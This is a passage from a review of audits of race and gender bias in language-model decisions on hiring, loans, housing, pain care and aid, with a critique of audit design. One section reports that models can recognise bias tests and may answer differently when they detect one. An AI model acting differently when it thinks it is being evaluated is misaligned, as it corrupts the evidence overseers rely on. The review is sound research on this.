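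Any small edit to a résumé can change its vector, so a change in ranking after a name swap is not necessarily a response to race or sex. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), another audit of résumé retrieval, includes a control that swaps random characters or removes line breaks to measure how much the ranking changes when the applicant's identity stays the same.

### Choosing one name from eight

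In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B each to pick the best candidate for a job from a list of eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They told the models that the candidates had similar education and experience, but provided no résumés. The team used 320 names and 40 occupations, shuffled the lists and ran 400 prompts per occupation.

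Averaging the published figures over all 40 occupations gives these shares of the selections:

| Names | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| White men | 19.7% | 13.9% |
| Black women | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Equal share | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both models chose women more often than men overall, but white women received most of the benefit. GPT-3.5 chose white women most often in 28 of the 40 occupations, and Llama-3 did so in 26. GPT-3.5 did not choose Black women most often in any occupation, and Llama-3 did so only for singer.

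Black women were chosen more often than Black men but far less often than the separate race and gender gaps predict. For GPT-3.5, the additive prediction is 5.5 + 41.5 − 19.7 = 27.3% and the ratio prediction is about 12%, but the actual share was 8.1%. For Llama-3, the additive and ratio predictions are about 30% and 17%, but the actual share was 9.9%. Both formulas therefore give a negative interaction in both models, whereas Wilson and Caliskan's comparisons suggest a smaller racial penalty among women than among men.

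The averages also hide stereotypes about particular jobs. GPT-3.5 chose Black women for 1.0% of software engineering positions and Llama-3 for 1.2%, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Both models chose them more often than chance for social workers, housekeepers, flight attendants, nurses and singers.

Bloomberg's 11% for software engineers was much closer to an equal share, perhaps because its models had résumés to compare. In their name-only test, Nghiem and colleagues gave the models no relevant difference between candidates but still made them choose, which can exaggerate a weak preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that an apparent disadvantage against applicants with Anglo markers disappeared when models could declare a tie. The name-only test is good evidence of what the two models associate with each job, but much weaker evidence of whom they would pick from full applications.

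### Selected less often, but not always paid less

Nghiem and colleagues also asked the same models to recommend salaries for one person at a time. They used 28 occupations, with 20 real biographies for each, and removed details that revealed the original person's sex. They then inserted each of the 320 names into every biography. The table shows in how many occupations the average offer differed significantly from the offer for white men:

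| Names | GPT-3.5: lower | GPT-3.5: higher | Llama-3: lower | Llama-3: higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |

The models offered women lower salaries than men in most of the occupations with a significant gender gap, even though they had favoured women in selection. White women were chosen most often but usually offered less than white men. Black women were rarely chosen, yet their salary offers were higher than white men's about as often as they were lower. In software engineering, Llama-3 almost never selected Black women but recommended salaries 0.4% higher for them than for white men.

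Most salary gaps were below 2%, though a few were much larger. For surgeons, Llama-3 recommended salaries 4.8% lower for Black women than for white men, a difference of about $19,400 a year. When the model was given no biography, its average offer to Black women surgeons was 10.2% below the average for all candidates, while its offer to white men was 13.3% above it.

Nghiem and colleagues suggest that post-training may have caused the mismatch between selection and pay, but they did not test this. The change of format could also explain it, since a slight preference can decide which candidate a model chooses but change a salary by only a few hundred dollars. The researchers advise against asking a model to choose one person from a list, because doing so may magnify its preferences.

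### FAIRE and recent rankings

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, compared scoring with ranking in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the racial ranking test, each model ordered five different résumés, one for each racial group, from best (1) to worst (5). An average rank of 3 would show no preference:

| Model | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Native American |
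|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o-mini ranked Black applicants 1.5 places above white applicants on average. When it scored résumés one at a time, with race signalled by the applicant's experience, the difference was only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. But the ranking prompt described each résumé as having a different race label and instructed the model to list the labels in order. This made race far more prominent than a name would, so comparing applicants with each other may not fully explain the larger gap.

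In a separate test of two résumés, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the man first about 89% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini ranked the woman first about 75% of the time. The figures printed for GPT-4o cannot be right, because the average ranks of two applicants must add up to 3, but Wen and colleagues give 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women. They tested race and gender separately, so FAIRE has no result for Black women.

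*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) combines ethnicity and gender, but for Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian applicants, and it uses cultural details in anonymous résumés instead of names. When models compared applicants directly, women ranked below men in the Chinese and Caucasian groups but above them in the Indian and Malay groups. When models scored applicants and then drew up a shortlist, women ranked below men in all four groups, and Malay women came last. The direct-comparison results for Indian and Malay women resemble Wilson and Caliskan's finding that Black women did better than Black men, but these groups and signals are too different to show how current models would rank Black women's names.

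## Loans, medical care and other decisions outside hiring

When language models judge job applicants one at a time, many slightly favour women and Black applicants, and Black women's names seldom come last. Many models show a similar pattern in audits of loans, rentals and medical care, but mortgage lending is a large exception. Most of these audits state the person's race and sex explicitly. In two that also used names, the advantage for Black people weakened or disappeared.

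### Seventy yes-or-no decisions

Anthropic ran an early audit of this kind on its own model Claude 2.0, which it has since replaced many times. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to write 70 scenarios that each end in a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They then put the questions to Claude 2.0.

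In one version of the test, the prompt stated the person's age, race and gender. Nine ages, five racial groups and three genders made 135 variants of each scenario. The other version stated the age and used a name to suggest the race and gender.

To catch small effects, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of counting answers. They converted each result to log-odds:

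score = ln(*P*(yes) / *P*(no))

They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates each trait's average effect while allowing the effect to differ between scenarios. Each estimate is the change in the log-odds of a "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man. An effect of +0.5, for example, would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%.

When prompts stated race and gender explicitly, Claude 2.0 favoured women over men and Black people over white people. When names implied them instead, the effects were smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. This may be partly because a name is a less certain sign of race than an explicit label.

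The regression adds a race effect to a gender effect and has no interaction term. It therefore implies that Black women benefit from both advantages, but the researchers did not test this.

The scores also depend on "yes" being good for the person, which is not always true. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused the scenarios but dropped five, including two in which "yes" meant blocking someone's calls or permanently suspending their account. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 scenarios. Two reversed questions out of 70 are unlikely to change the overall result, but they would distort any analysis of those two scenarios.

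Tamkin and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps by adding instructions to the prompt. In some prompts, they told the model that discrimination is illegal. In others, they told it that the demographic details had been included because of a technical fault, and that it should decide as if it had never seen them. They also asked the model to reason aloud about how to avoid discrimination. Combining the legal warning with the instruction to ignore demographics nearly eliminated the gaps, and the model's answers still closely tracked its original ones. A similar instruction did not remove the gaps in the Texas teaching audit.

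### Credit and rental applications in 2026

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) suggests that the advantage with explicit labels has persisted in newer models. Chupilkin asked 18 models from 12 developers to rate applicants from 0 to 100 for a $10,000 personal loan, a final job interview and a one-bedroom flat. Each prompt labelled the applicant as a man or woman, Black or white, young or old, a citizen of a Western or non-Western country, and with or without a degree. Income, credit score, experience and other relevant facts stayed the same. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times for each decision.

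The first three columns of figures are the published average effects, in points. The last is the sum of the race and gender effects:

| Decision | Women over men | Black over white | Degree over no degree | Black women over white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Job interview | 0.37 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 1.51 |
| Flat rental | 0.72 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 2.34 |

Among applicants with degrees, Black women had the highest average of the four groups in all three decisions. The title's comparison is less informative about race and gender because its eight groups also differ in education, with white men without degrees at the bottom and Black women with degrees at the top. The degree alone accounts for more than half of the gap between those two groups for the loan and the interview, and about a third for the flat.

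The average job interview rating was 94.7, so gaps of one or two points would rarely matter with a cutoff of 80 but could decide who makes a shortlist.

The models agreed least on loans. All 18 favoured Black applicants for the interview and the flat, but only 14 did so for the loan. Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that gave Black loan applicants lower ratings.

### Mortgages

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found a large penalty for Black applicants in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from federal records for 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked the model whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

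GPT-4 Turbo recommended loan approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same file. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. Lowering the credit score by 61 points affected approval about half as much as labeling the applicant as Black.

The penalty was larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the regression implies an approval gap of 13.3 percentage points and an interest rate gap of 0.47 percentage points. On a typical loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

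In another experiment, the researchers included applications with no race label. Applicants labelled white did slightly better than unlabelled ones and those labelled Black did much worse, so most of the gap between the two groups came from a penalty for the Black label. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names instead of labels and again found worse recommendations for Black applicants. They varied sex in a separate experiment and found no strong evidence of an average gap between men and women. They cite Crenshaw and call the harm intersectional, but they mean the combination of race and poor credit. Their experiments did not test whether Black women fared worse than Black men.

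Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. The researchers did not expect lenders to use a general chatbot to approve mortgages. They chose the task partly because strict fair-lending laws might have made the models more careful.

Bowen and colleagues found a penalty and Chupilkin found an advantage, but both used explicit labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference. Chupilkin included much newer models than Bowen and colleagues, who ran their main test in April 2024. Model age cannot fully explain the difference either, because Claude 2.0, which is older still, favoured Black people across the 70 scenarios it was given. The kind of loan and the form of the answer may also matter, but nobody has given the same models both tasks.

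Other lending audits add to the disagreement:

| Audit | Cue | Result for Black applicants compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, mortgages | Label, then name | Fewer approvals and higher interest rates |
| Chupilkin, personal loans | Label | Slightly higher ratings in 14 of 18 models |
| *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, mortgages | Label | Better interest rates in one model, Command R, with a simple prompt |
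| Tripathy and Buckmann, mortgages | Name | No detectable gap |

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that racial differences in interest rates were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt contained a fuller application. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, using 15 Black and 15 white names. Google's Gemma 3 approved the two groups at similar rates, and the margin between its probabilities of approval and denial was also similar. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant effect of names on lending. These two results are fair evidence that some recent models treat Black and white names alike in simple credit decisions, but neither shows how models respond to a stated race.

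Discrimination in housing can also occur before anyone applies. Steering, which American fair housing law forbids, means directing home seekers of different races to different neighbourhoods. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a 2024 audit found that GPT-4 did this, and that its default recommendations most closely resembled those it gave white people. Approval rates do not measure this harm, because a Black renter may never see the listings that a white renter gets.

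### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States treat pain less in Black patients than in white patients. In one emergency department study, doctors gave opioids to 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain. A model trained on medical writing could have learned either pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit by Young and Matthews from November 2026, is the most thorough test of whether current models have done so.

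The researchers began with six emergency and surgical cases they had drafted with Claude, including a broken thigh and a kidney stone. Each case included the patient's history, vital signs and behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg. A pilot version also included the patient's own pain rating, but the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Like the numeric anchors in the Stanford audit, the rating left little room for race or sex to influence the answers, so the researchers removed it.

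They presented each case under eight identities, combining four racial groups with two sexes. One version stated the identity, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and the other gave only a name, with two names for each identity. The Black women's names were Lakisha Washington and Tamika Jefferson. Models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller.

The researchers then added 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset designed to test for bias in pain treatment. In each case, the model had to decide whether to offer an opioid and, if so, at a low or high dose. The audit covered 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 answers.

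None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six did when the researchers corrected within each model separately. All six came from the Q-Pain cases with explicit labels, and all favoured Black patients:

| Model | Patients | Outcome | Difference from white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black men | Pain rating | +0.15 |
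| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Pain rating | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Opioid offered | +10.3 percentage points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black women | Opioid offered | +10.0 percentage points |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Black women | Pain rating | +0.16 |
| Beam 501B | Black women | Pain rating | +0.17 |

When names signaled race and gender, no difference for Black women was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered opioids 6.7 percentage points less often to patients with Black women's names than to those with white men's names, but a gap of that size could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. The audit compared every group with white men and did not calculate an interaction between race and gender.

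The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. Equivalence tests on the Q-Pain cases placed all but one of the 238 rating differences within a quarter point of zero. For opioid offers, nine differences might exceed ten percentage points. Many models offered an opioid to nearly every patient, which left little room for a patient's identity to change the answer.

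One white man's name, Greg Baker, accounted for almost all of Gemma 3's apparent tendency to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. The other white man's name, Todd Walsh, scored about the same as the other groups' names. The researchers might have wrongly reported a bias against white men if they had used only Greg Baker instead of two names per group.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. White men received the high dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. Even two copies of Gemma 3, running on different software and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points.

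An older paper, *Q-Pain*, suggests that the bias is possible. It found significant differences in treatment between combinations of race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had not gone through modern post-training. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no such gap in several Qwen models, so the result may depend on the version or the task.

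### When more treatment is not better

A higher salary offer is good for the applicant, but a higher opioid dose may relieve pain or cause an overdose. The clinician behind the Q-Pain cases recommended a low dose in all 50. If a model gave Black women the high dose more often, an auditor could call this generosity or dangerous prescribing. Young and Matthews therefore do not treat a higher dose as better care.

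The same problem affects a larger, peer-reviewed audit that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes it, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Given the same clinical details, models sent patients labelled Black to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than the reference group. Faster care could save a life, but an unnecessary procedure carries risks, and an unneeded mental health referral could lead staff to take physical symptoms less seriously. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes, which could be a privilege, or wasteful if the scan was unnecessary.

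Racial gaps in medical predictions are hard to interpret. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of white patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. A doctor might respond to a worse prognosis by treating the patient more urgently, or by giving up sooner. The study also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted longer hospital stays for white patients, which could mean more thorough care or slower recovery.

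Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring errors instead of the amount of treatment, because an error is a disadvantage whether it leads to too much treatment or too little. Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, on which the accuracy of 12 models differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. They also cite an audit of emergency triage by Jarrett and colleagues that compared the priorities models assigned with what later happened to the patients. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race did not.

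The answers an audit counts as correct can be biased. If auditors used past prescriptions as the correct answers, a model that undertreated Black women as doctors have done would score well. Giving the same answer for patients of every race is not always right either. Sickle cell disease, one of the six cases in the pain audit, is far more common among Black Americans, so a doctor who has not yet made a diagnosis may have good reason to consider it sooner in a Black patient. In the audit, the diagnosis was already known, so this reason for treating patients differently did not apply.

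## Experiments that change the design of the audit

The hiring audits disagree about which names models favour, but they used different models, names, applications and questions, so comparing their results cannot show which of these differences explains the disagreement. Two experiments from 2026 kept the names and cases fixed and changed the form of the question. In the first, on charitable aid, models slightly favoured Black people when rating requests one at a time but not when ranking them. The second used the same names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its planned comparisons showed a reliable gap.

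### Rating and ranking the same requests

For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or the cost of education, modeled on about 1.3 million GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. Each appeal was paired with a name from each of eight groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women), giving 600 requests. Each group had five full names, such as Latoya Washington and Aisha Washington for Black women. Survey respondents had rated the names about equally for competence and hard work, so a racial gap is less likely to reflect those impressions.

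Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did three tasks. They rated the priority of single requests from 1 to 5, ranked small sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the same sets. These are the gaps compared with white claimants, with 95% intervals. Positive figures favour the minority group:

| Task | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) |
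| Ranking, in places | No detectable gap | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

These gaps are small. A gain of 0.09 points is equivalent to rating one Black claimant in 11 a point higher. A loss of 0.067 places is equivalent to an Asian and a white claimant swapping neighbouring places in one ranking out of 30. The ratings showed no gap between men and women.

Lukk argues that design choices alone can produce the contradictory findings of earlier audits. The experiment supports only part of that claim for Black names, because their advantage disappeared in the rankings but did not turn into a penalty. A switch from rating to ranking also cannot explain the Stanford audit, which found disadvantages for Black names with prompts about one person at a time.

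### Transparent and disguised comparisons

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In a transparent audit, the requests in a prompt are identical except for the names. In a disguised audit, each name comes with a different story, so the prompt looks more like a real set of requests. One such prompt cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of its story. Lukk therefore rotated them in a pattern called a Graeco-Latin square:

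| Prompt | First request | Second request | Third request | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

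Over the four prompts, each race appears with each story once and in each position once. If a model favors story 2, or whichever request comes first, all four races benefit equally.

The disguise made models much less likely to split the money equally. When the requests differed only in the race that the name suggested, the median model split the money equally in 100% of prompts, compared with 2% in the disguised version. For gender, the share of equal splits fell from 100% to 28%. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the undisguised prompts that varied race.

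The average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones, where an equal share was $2,500. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring their direction, so these figures don't show which group received less, and chance differences don't cancel out. Suppose the difference between a white and a Black claimant's award varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of $800. Over 120 prompts, the average difference would have a standard error of about $73, and its size would average about $58 even if the model ignored race. Equal splitting removes nearly all of this noise from the transparent prompts. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may therefore be chance, and the $121 gap doesn't mean that Black claimants received $121 less.

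An early draft of *AgentFairBench* made a related mistake. It compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias, but with six groups, chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25.

The reason for a claimant's hardship mattered much more than the name. Models gave people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people who had caused their own hardship. They gave people who had caused their own hardship $691 more than people whose hardship came from something stigmatised, such as drinking.

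### The same names in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether switching from rating to ranking has the same effect in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They combined Lukk's 40 names with 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases from *AgentFairBench*. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. Including additional checks, they made 40,726 requests.

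The researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's, in three fields and three formats. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For Black and white names in hiring, the main results were:

| Format | Gap (positive favours Black names) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
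| Yes or no to an interview | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 places | −0.15 to 0.20 |

The rating gap is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size. Lending ratings showed nearly the same advantage for Black names, 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074). In a single test, a result that strong would occur by chance about once in 400 times, which misses the corrected threshold of about one in 720 for the strongest of 36 results. A small advantage for Black names is still plausible in hiring and lending ratings. In triage, the gap was almost exactly zero.

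Vohra and Ravikiran decided before collecting data that their main test would be whether Black applicants did better in hiring ratings than in hiring rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one, so they rely more on other evidence.

One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks produced a false racial gap. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below white names, but a scheduling error had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications scored 2.96 on average, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 standard deviations. A subset of cases can therefore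 look random even though its applications are no longer matched across names.

### How small a ranking penalty the data exclude

The analysis found the gaps that the researchers planted in the triage rankings, which confirms that it can find large effects, but not that it could find one as small as Lukk's 0.067 places. The researchers' equivalence tests are more informative.

As limits, they used the gaps that Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The original hiring sample, with 150 disguised ranking prompts, was too small to exclude a ranking gap of that size. After seeing this result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 prompts. The combined estimate was 0.008 places in favour of Black names, with a standard error of 0.027, so the 90% interval is

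0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The whole interval lies within 0.067 of zero. The paper gives 0.052 as the bound on a penalty, but 0.052 is the end of the interval where Black names have an advantage. On the penalty side, the interval ends at about 0.036.

The added prompts covered only hiring. The smallest ranking gap that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field.

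The hiring equivalence test compared only Black and white applicants. Lukk found a 0.067-place ranking penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants, so the two experiments agree about Black names in rankings. Whether Asian applicants face a small penalty in hiring rankings remains open.

For ratings, the equivalence test narrowly excluded an advantage as large as Lukk's, with a bound of 0.084 points against the limit of 0.090.

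### Why the two experiments may differ

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places behind white claimants (interval −0.173 to 0.044), close to the published figure, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher than white claimants' (interval −0.133 to 0.544). Both differences were in the same direction as Lukk's, but chance could explain both. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that something about the aid requests, and not just the age of the models, produces the pattern.

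Audits also differ in whether they allow ties. Lukk's ranking task did not let the model treat requests as equal, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks. A model that must put identical cases in order has to use something irrelevant, such as the name or the position in the list. *Beyond the Name* compared the two rules directly, using pairs of résumés that differed in cultural details, in a section on community activities and interests, rather than in names. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first résumé, and minority applicants appeared to be chosen only 39% as often as Anglo applicants.

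However, ties probably explain only part of Lukk's ranking result. From the released data, Vohra and Ravikiran calculated that the Asian penalty was 0.050 places in transparent prompts and 0.075 in disguised ones. The disguised requests differed from one another, and the models they tested never tied a whole set of differing profiles, though ties were allowed. Some of Lukk's models also gave tied ranks, against the rules, in 6.8% of the transparent prompts about race. Counting those answers as ties instead of discarding them changed the overall Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 places.

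Differences in the applicants' quality may also matter. Lukk wrote stories that were meant to be interchangeable, while Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised prompts mixed profiles from four levels of quality, so names may have had less influence in the second experiment. Neither experiment varied only the tie rule or only the differences in quality.

*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, a student project at Texas A&M University by Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues, found a much larger effect of format. The team gave identical résumés to four models. When the models scored each résumé separately, all differences between groups were below one point out of 100. When the models ranked the résumés, white women's names came first in 40% of trials, compared with an expected 25%, and Black names ranked 0.28 places lower on average than white names. The pattern held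 across eight wordings of the prompt, except that GPT favoured Black men over white women. Because the résumés were identical, a slight preference may have been enough to produce these rankings.

### The advantage of coming first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first profile in the list gained 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest of the twelve demographic gaps in the same rankings. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the data show that position mattered about as much as any demographic trait but don't establish that it mattered more.

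In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for a job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then repeated each choice with the names swapped. Most models substantially favoured the first candidate. When they rated the CVs separately, they gave women slightly higher scores, but Rozado calls the difference negligible. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) found that the order of candidates also had a marked influence when they differed in ethnicity. Differences between ethnic groups were extremely small, and in decisions with a favourable outcome they disappeared once the prompt no longer stated ethnicity explicitly.

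Unlike an auditor who shuffles the list, an employer might always use the same order. If that order is alphabetical, a preference for early candidates would disadvantage people called Washington, whatever the model associates with the name.

### Why models treat identical cases equally

A model that treats cases equally in a transparent audit may have recognised a bias test, learned to respond neutrally to such prompts, or correctly found no reason to distinguish between the cases. The evidence does not clearly separate these explanations.

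Models can identify transparent audits when asked. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When given a list of possible answers, models chose a test of fairness or demographic bias for every transparent prompt about race. But they also chose it for 74% of disguised prompts that contained no racial comparison, which suggests that the list led them to that answer. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of transparent prompts as bias tests and only 2% of disguised ones. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, an article on a study by Needham and colleagues, likewise reports that models detect tests well but too often mistake other interactions for tests.

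If a model identifies a test afterwards, that does not prove that recognition affected its original answer. Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias that came from the models' own values. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its behaviour.

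A model could also respond to the features of a bias test without inferring its purpose. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined which pronouns six open models associated with physical traits such as baldness or long hair. Each prompt was worded in several ways, with or without an explicit instruction and with or without a mention of gender. One asked for the word that comes to mind on hearing the trait, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun". To measure the effect of the wording, Gao and Kreiss added up the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halved the total. If "he" fell from 60% to 20% and "they" rose from 20% to 60%, the score would be 0.4. The average score was about 0.5 for most models.

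The wording that looked more like a gender test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss added more explicit references to gender to two existing bias tests, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed. They stress that this behavior does not require awareness of being tested, because models may simply have learned that text resembling a bias test usually continues in more neutral language. However, part of the change in pronouns may have come from asking for a gendered pronoun instead of any word, rather than from the prompt's resemblance to a test. The experiment also measured pronoun choice, not decisions about named people.

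The simplest explanation is that models follow the principle that people with identical needs should receive identical amounts. The best evidence for this comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who also gave models sets of identical profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Models tied all of these sets, as they did all the sets that differed in race. In Lukk's experiment, models almost never split money equally when the requests gave different reasons for the hardship, even though the rest of the text was the same. Both results are consistent with models treating people alike unless they detect a relevant difference.

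Lukk considers this explanation but objects that a principle of equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is, and that the same models produced gaps once he disguised the comparison. How strong this objection is depends on how much of the $121 gap is due to chance. The hobby experiment does not resolve the question either, because models described the hobby prompts as bias tests just as often as the prompts about race. Lukk suggests studying a model whose whole training process is public, so that researchers could trace where the behaviour comes from.

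Whichever explanation is right, a model's equal treatment of identical cases doesn't show how it would choose between people whose cases differ.

### Results for Black women

Lukk's appendix describes 60 prompts in which a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man submit the same request. The median model gave each of them $2,500 every time, so the interaction between race and gender was zero. But these prompts were all transparent, and the same models also split the money equally in other transparent prompts. Lukk did not create a disguised version, gives no separate figure for Black women on any task, and reports the interaction only as one component of each model's overall bias score.

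The released answers could provide a better estimate of how race and gender interact. Each disguised prompt about race used only women's names or only men's names, so the racial gap could be compared between the two sets, in conditions where models rarely split the money equally.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black with white applicants and women with men, but they did not estimate results for Black women separately, so their 36 null results do not show whether Black women fare differently. An advantage for Black women could cancel out a penalty for Black men, as it nearly did in GPT-3.5's résumé scores. They could check this with their existing data, since each model rated 60 profiles with Black women's names in each field, but the estimate would be imprecise. The margin of error for the overall racial gap in hiring ratings is about 0.045 points. For the interaction between race and gender,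 it would be roughly twice that, which is as large as the rating advantage they set out to test.

*AgentFairBench*, the source of their profiles, does give one result for Black women. Three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B judged profiles one at a time, with Black, white and Hispanic names for each sex. The researchers also varied the prompt, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an imagined debate between two reviewers, but disparity did not increase steadily as the instructions became more elaborate. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed significant differences between the groups after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

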